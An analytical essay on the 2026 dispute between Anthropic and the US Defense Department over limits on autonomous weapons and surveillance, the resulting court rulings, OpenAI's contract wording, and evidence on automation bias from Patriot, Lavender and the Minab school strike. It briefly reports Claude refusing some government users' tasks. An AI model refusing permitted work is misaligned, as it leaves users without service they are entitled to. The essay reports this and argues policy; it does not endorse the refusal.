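Anthropic's Claude models became available to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. From March 2025, the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While these restrictions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility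 clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. The company's later statement on the dispute mentions only two exceptions, so the wider ban may have been among the restrictions it gave up during negotiations.

### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the term "any lawful use" in all the department's contracts for AI services.

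Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", might also prove critical one day. But he considered today's models too unreliable to power them, and wrote that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

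Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

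*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned down the department's "best and final" offer. The company said the new contract language "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei also noted that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other its product as essential to national security.

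### The exclusion and the lawsuits

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

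The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which largely explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the designation under this law on 26 March, and remarked that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she decided four of five claims in Anthropic's favour, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded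 the statute. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban and had told the company that they were "very close".

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation made under this law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict.

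The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that the department could not be certain Claude would perform as needed. Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing operation abroad. The majority held that a company that trains restrictions into a model "manipulates" it in the sense of the 2018 law, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

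There is little evidence of refusals involving weapons. The case Lin examined involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Neither court decided whether an AI model should direct weapons, or how much human control the law requires. But the Washington ruling may discourage companies from enforcing such limits. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce the ban technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A more effective limit would be built into the model or the software around it, but under the Washington majority's reasoning, such a restriction is grounds for exclusion. Seventeen former national security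 officials objected to the ruling in October, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction stops the government from using section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 law remains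 in force. Contractors must therefore still treat that designation as binding, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### The clause OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which bars using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The page also reproduces the contract's language on weapons, which is narrower than that red line.

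The contract allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", almost exactly the term that Anthropic had refused. It requires this use to be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Including the department's operational requirements as a limit is odd, since they could just as easily be a reason to do more.

The department then promises not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons". The red line does not contain the word "independently". A model that recommends a target to an officer, or passes on the officer's order, is not directing a weapon independently, so this promise does not rule out either use.

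The promise also applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Under the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, senior officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The clause therefore does not prohibit any use of autonomous weapons that the department's own rules allow. It does let OpenAI terminate the contract if the department breaks those rules. Similarly, the contract bars the model from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" only if existing rules require a person's approval.

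Another sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its limits. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and the foundational treatise on American contract law that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives OpenAI's claim little support, because the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the condition about human control refers to law and policy without a date. The disagreement began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the White House ordered the department to update the directive.

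OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the deal sound firmer. He said that the department agreed with the company's principles and "we put them into our agreement". One principle he named was "human responsibility for the use of force", but the published clause does not contain that phrase. A blogger, drew337494, asked in *Perfectly Transparent* what form the principles took in the agreement.

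OpenAI's technical argument is stronger. The department can use the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI also keeps full discretion over the safety software it runs, which includes classifiers that check whether a use crosses the company's red lines. Security-cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" too, but they are engineers and safety researchers who help the government and improve the systems, not people who approve attacks.

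OpenAI has some technical means of enforcing its terms, which it presents as an advantage over companies that rely mainly on usage policies. The findings in California partly support this. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its terms, although they were stricter than OpenAI's.

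Limiting OpenAI's models to cloud access rules out some autonomous weapons, because a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot reach a model in a data centre. With a working link, a model in a data centre could still carry out an attack like the one the D.C. Circuit described as a possible use of Claude, in which the model classifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for engagement are satisfied, and launches a strike. OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and staff to prevent this.

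### What each wording permits

Applying the wordings to two uses makes their differences clearer. In the first, a model ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike. In the second, a model guides a drone after launch, searches an area and chooses what to hit. The answers in the table are inferred from the wording, since no court has interpreted any of these terms in such a case.

| Wording | Ranking targets for an officer | Guiding a drone that selects its own target |
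|---|---|---|
| "No fully autonomous weapons" | Permitted | Prohibited, though perhaps not if someone can stop the attack |
| "Human responsibility for the use of force" | Permitted if the officer answers for the decision | Permitted if a commander answers for the launch |
| "All lawful uses" | Permitted if the attack is lawful | Permitted if the user considers the attack lawful |
| OpenAI's clause | Permitted, unless the model takes over a decision that the rules reserve for a person | Prohibited only where existing rules require human control |

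None of these wordings would prevent a model from steering a drone towards a vehicle, as long as a person had already selected that vehicle as the target.

Anthropic's refusal is the only one of the four that clearly restricts the second use, but much depends on the word "entirely" in Amodei's definition. If a supervisor watches the drone and can call off its attack, the department's directive still classifies it as an autonomous weapon, but people are not entirely out of the loop. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" in Anthropic's terms of use might or might not cover this drone. If the drone strikes only unoccupied radars, whether its use is "lethal" is also debatable.

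Human responsibility is a weaker demand, because it requires someone to answer for an attack without giving that person any means to direct it. In the earlier example, the commander who ordered the six-hour search could accept full responsibility for the result, which would satisfy the principle without reducing the danger to civilian traffic.

After the talks in Geneva, governments still disagreed about what the law permits. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" will in practice have to accept its customer's interpretation of the law, at least until a court or another authority rejects it.

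### Who should set the limits?

The government's case is partly about democracy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the American people must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

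The operational concern is serious because a commander who learns during a mission that the software will not perform a task may lose soldiers. Commanders can plan around a known restriction more easily than an unexpected refusal, but only if both sides interpret the restriction the same way, and they may not have. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, but Steptoe reports that the appeals court accepted evidence that the company had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms.

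Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not stop the government from using another company's product for it. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own vendor, but objected to the punishment beyond that choice. The democratic argument is therefore a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. The argument would also be stronger if a legislature had decided how much human control autonomous weapons need, but much of the American policy is in a directive that the department writes and can revise by itself.

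The company's main argument was about reliability. Amodei wrote in an email of 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the department's expertise. The developer is better placed to judge this. Government lawyers told the California court that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Texas Public Radio reported. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is also a reason to listen when a developer warns that its product is not ready.

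The argument that models are too unreliable to select targets may stop applying as they improve. Amodei's public statement does not specify what error rate would be good enough, so neither the department nor an outsider could tell when the restriction should end. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Those values explain why it was willing to lose the contract, but they give the department less reason to agree than evidence of failures would.

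### What a ban on full autonomy leaves out

All four wordings in the table permit a model to rank targets. Critics argue that this makes a refusal of full autonomy much less important than it sounds. A ban on full autonomy still allows software to search surveillance images, identify possible targets, track more of them than human staff could, and match them with weapons, as long as a person gives the final approval. The companies can truthfully say that they do not power fully autonomous weapons even if their models do most of the work that leads to a strike. Amodei's list of what Claude did for the department includes intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to The Week, the military was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran in late March.

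Suppose a model finds 400 vehicles in images of a district and shows an officer the 20 it ranks as most likely to be military. Three of the 20 are civilian. The officer can reject any of them, but whether they reject those three depends on what they can see and how long they have to look. A ban on full autonomy guarantees that an officer is involved, but not that they have good images or enough time.

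The reliability argument also applies to ranking, because a model that misidentifies a vehicle while guiding a drone can make the same mistake while compiling a list. Anthropic's position depends on a person catching enough of these errors to make ranking acceptable, and Amodei gives no evidence for this in his statement.

The ban still has some use despite this criticism, because an officer who must approve a strike can refuse. Keeping models out of targeting altogether would not be sensible, since they can also warn of nearby civilians. The ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" applications that Fortune reported would have come closer to covering recommendations, but it might also have excluded such warnings. A contract could instead require the software to show the evidence for each target and how certain the identification is, as Palantir proposed to the House of Lords in 2023, or set a minimum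 time for review. The clause OpenAI published contains no such conditions.

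## Does a person in the loop really control the outcome?

AI companies that let their models rank targets rely on a person to catch the models' mistakes. Automation bias can make that person miss them. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this bias: errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which the user rejects a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

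### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in images belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most rounds a human analyst or an AI then suggested an answer, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

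Participants changed their answers in 23% of cases. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

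Soldiers might do better than the public because of their training, or worse because they are used to relying on machines under pressure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

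Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to be misled, but their rate of about one in twelve was much higher than the one in twenty-six across all trials.

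Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials counted is about the same as the number of easier-round trials in which an AI gave any advice, so it seems to include those where the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Counting this way would also make automation bias look rarer than it was, because wrong advice could not change an answer that was already wrong.

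The experiment's results are hard to apply to combat. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software may see the recommendation first and so have no judgement of their own to compare it with. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which no armed force would tolerate in a real system. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore check a reliable system's advice less carefully.

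The cadets were volunteers from a single course, not experienced officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the software had missed.

Other research gives some reason to think professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks in their own field, and three others that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. A targeting officer is also an expert doing a realistic task, but one who must get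 through a long list by morning is under pressure to hurry, as the Mechanical Turk workers were.

Operators can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

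### The Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. A Patriot battery consists of launchers, a radar and a control station with a crew. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory to classify it as friendly or hostile. The crew can authorise each launch or leave the battery in an automatic mode.

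On 23 March an RAF Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the Patriot's own. The RAF's board of inquiry found these criteria very broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The Patriot crew sent out an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no valid reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), and they fired, killing both airmen.

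The board concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly and rely on the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at the radar and disabled what turned out to be a Patriot battery, injuring no one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the Pentagon would look closely at the automatic mode, in which the radar may lock on to a target without the operator intervening.

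Then, on 2 April, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters told the crew to bring their launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired, killing the pilot. A person had approved the launch against the Tornado, whereas this crew were only supervising, but no one in either case knew enough to prevent the mistake.

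The Pentagon's investigation found that the Patriot's automated functions had contributed to the misidentifications, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The organisation's practice of running the system on its automatic settings by default also contributed. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after these incidents, argues that automation increases the need for training. A crew that steps in only when the computer is wrong must understand it well enough to recognise its mistakes.

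Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, place these incidents in a longer history. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, examined several well-known failures, and concluded that decades of automation had gradually reduced the operator's part in specific decisions to use force. Operators now have a small but extremely difficult task, because they must judge within seconds whether the system has misidentified what it detected. Bode and Watts think operators need to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and be able to question its proposals. They also warn that governments treat these systems as proof that human control is adequate, so a poor standard may spread to other weapons.

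The catalogue of accidents shows how control fails but not how often, because it covers cases where something went wrong and does not record how many times an operator stopped a mistaken launch. A 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may eventually add to this evidence. The United States and Kuwait have acknowledged the incident, but had not explained it when New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* appeared. Most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

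### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Air-defence crews must decide quickly because the threat is fast. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that Israeli officers approved strikes on people in their homes in Gaza almost as quickly, although no incoming missile required it. The investigation, for the Israeli online magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It describes Lavender as an AI-based system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, and says that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence.

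In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that the investigation also put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors, because it cannot distinguish a militant from another man who shares his name or has inherited his phone.

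The Israeli military disputes this. It has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but says that the data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues also say, in a footnote, that the account of strikes approved in seconds is likely incorrect. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept, but they present no evidence of their own. Nobody outside the military has been able to examine its approval records, so the 20-second figure remains one officer's description of their own practice, which others may or may not have shared.

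If Kahn and colleagues are right, the officer who approved each strike still had less control than the approval suggests. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of error has determined how many mistakes there will be before any reviewer sees a name.

### What a hurried check is worth

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a hurried reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones and approves the other 80, along with all 900 correct ones. A person has then approved all 980 targets on the final list, but the review has only reduced the share that are wrong from 10% to 8.2%.

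At 20 seconds each, the review takes about five and a half hours. A slower reviewer who catches four errors in five would let 20 through, or 2.2% of the final list. If the slower review took ten minutes per target, one person would need 167 hours, about four working weeks. The catch rates and the ten minutes are assumptions, but catching more errors does take more time, which is why a force that bought the software for speed would be tempted by the shorter review.

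Additional reviewers help only if they can notice different things. If five hurried reviewers checked in turn and each caught a fifth of the remaining errors, about 33 out of 100 would get through. If all five relied on the same faulty record, the last four would catch almost nothing new, and close to 80 would get through.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the system identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of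 US Central Command, has said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data while people made the final decision on what to strike.

Claude's role within Maven is less certain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

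On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school had a public website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall between them to some time from 2013 to 2016. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

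What is reported about the failure inside the American system comes mostly from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, they said that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The database continued to list the building as a military facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target before the war and remained highly confident in its classification.

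The officials blamed haste and cuts as well as bad data. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had cut some of the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some people at Central Command expected it to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The investigators' report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon has not published it. In October, sources told reporters that senior officials wanted to hold it back until after the midterm elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

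Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officers and other sources gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have revealed the school.

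The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. In both, the error began with an old human record, but they differ on whether trust in Maven helped it go uncorrected. The evidence that it did is testimony from officials who may want to spread the blame. If some staff did expect the software to flag stale data, and its maker did not consider that its job, then each relied on a check that nobody was making. That would be an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not test.

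Minab is much better evidence about human approval than about machines choosing targets on their own, because nobody has shown that a machine did so there. Many trained people reviewed the target over several stages, far more review than the 20 seconds in the Lavender account, and they approved it because nearly all of them were working from the same record.

The pace of the campaign matters even if the software made no mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A force that halves its error rate and strikes five times as many targets will still hit two and a half times as many wrong ones.

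### Drones that lose their operator

In Ukraine, jamming can cut the operator out partway through an attack. Many Ukrainian drones now have terminal guidance, in which the operator locks on to a vehicle on the screen and software then steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. Ukrainian firms sell this equipment openly, so its existence is well documented, but there is less evidence of how well it works. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. No independent trial has confirmed those figures.

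The operator of such a drone has already chosen the target and loses only the ability to call off the attack, perhaps for a few seconds. The remaining risk is that the software loses track of the targeted vehicle behind smoke or trees and locks on to another, or that someone climbs out of the targeted vehicle with their hands up. Nobody has published figures on how often either happens.

Letting the drone look for a target itself after losing the link would be a much larger step. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. According to the same article, Pentagon data put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. Neither figure measures how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, which would matter more for control. But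 both figures give a commander a practical reason to keep an operator choosing the target, whatever the law requires.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what may happen to a person in the loop after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected without warning, leaving control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the commentary afterwards blamed the pilots.

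The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position. The board of inquiry found fault with the classification criteria, the training and the missing equipment, although it could easily have called the deaths an operator's mistake because a person had pressed the button. Its findings show that an investigation can avoid creating a crumple zone if it examines how the operator came to be in that position.

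Elish's idea is a serious problem for anyone who values human control mainly because it secures accountability. If a named officer must approve each strike, that officer will be answerable for an error even if they could not have discovered it. A ministry may even prefer such an arrangement, because it provides a responsible person while barely slowing the strikes.

The concept should not excuse everyone who works with a machine, though. An officer who had time to look at recent images and did not bother is at fault. A fair test is whether a competent person could have found the error with the same time and information. If not, responsibility belongs with those who set the pace, chose the acceptable error rate or cut the staff. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's standing procedures require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come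 from the organisation's decision rather than from the operator's bias.

At Minab, the blame has instead been spread widely. Albergotti's sources hold thousands of intelligence workers responsible, Palantir blames the data, and Central Command's staff reportedly trusted the software. Because so many people each contributed a little, it may be that no individual is held accountable for the result.

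### Certify the weapon instead?

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, proposed in 2019 that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. She argued that people make poor decisions when they are short of time and information, as they usually are in war, so requiring an operator to approve or supervise each attack may add errors instead of removing them. She proposed forbidding a weapon's use until rigorous testing proves that it identifies its targets at least as well as people do. She thought that weapons aimed at fixed, known targets might meet this standard, but doubted that computer vision could yet meet it for targets that move or appear unexpectedly.

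The Tornado case supports her argument. Vigilance could not have given the Patriot crew more than a minute, but testers who flew friendly aircraft down ordinary approach routes might have found that the software classified some of them as missiles. Certification also gives the responsibility to people who have months to do the work.

A certificate, however, is valid only for conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. It must also specify how the weapon will be used. In the earlier loitering munition example, the same sensor had a 12% risk of a false match on a short mission but was almost certain to produce one on a long mission, so a certificate for the sensor alone would reveal very little. Every substantial change to the software would require new tests, which fits badly with the Pentagon's plans to adapt drones in rapid cycles.

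The gap exposed at Minab is harder to close because the error was in the data. Maven might have passed any reasonable test of its software and still have presented the school as a military building. A useful certificate would have to cover the databases, the people who update them and the links between them. Few regulators have attempted that for any technology, and the data change every day.

Another objection is that the law requires a commander to judge each attack, however well the weapon performs on average. Cummings could accept this and still be right about the approval stage. Commanders can decide where, when and against what to use a certified weapon without pretending to examine each match in the seconds before impact. Her argument is strongest for fast air defences and weakest for software that draws up target lists days in advance, because people then have time to check the targets,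 if their superiors let them. For target lists, testers should assess the software and its reviewers together, since the reviewers' performance depends on what the software shows them.

### What makes a review better

More time helps reviewers only if they can use it to learn something. A few more seconds would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the radar picture was about to change. The officers who reviewed the school could have looked at the same database entry for another hour and reached the same conclusion. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less and so had less reason to trust their own judgment.

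The most valuable improvement is probably to give reviewers information that does not come from the software or its sources. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the evidence behind a recommendation can hardly contradict it, but one with a current satellite image or a map of local schools can. Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best reduce automation bias prompt people to think critically and verify the answer independently. Explanations alone are less dependable, since simplistic or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some. The function is useful, but staff who come to rely on it may check even less themselves.

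It would also help to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. The aircraft experiments worked this way, which may be one reason participants followed so little of the wrong advice. Armed forces could do the same with at least a sample of targets, although this would use up some of the time the software saves.

The evidence on training is encouraging but indirect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Matched members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. But the cadets knew more about AI and were already better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, so their education may not explain the difference. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effect of a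 little knowledge, a short introductory course could make officers more trusting without improving their judgement. Training should include practice with the system's actual failures.

None of these experiments tested the authority to refuse. Their participants could reject advice without consequences, but an officer who delays a strike may have to explain why to a commander who wants 1,000 targets by the next day. In its memorandum on counter-drone weapons, for example, the Pentagon asks approving officials for written reasons when they refuse and treats delay as a risk. A force that wanted real review would make refusal at least as easy as approval and assign the job to people who are not judged by how many targets they approve. The civilian-harm team at Central Command could have done this, but it had only one person left.

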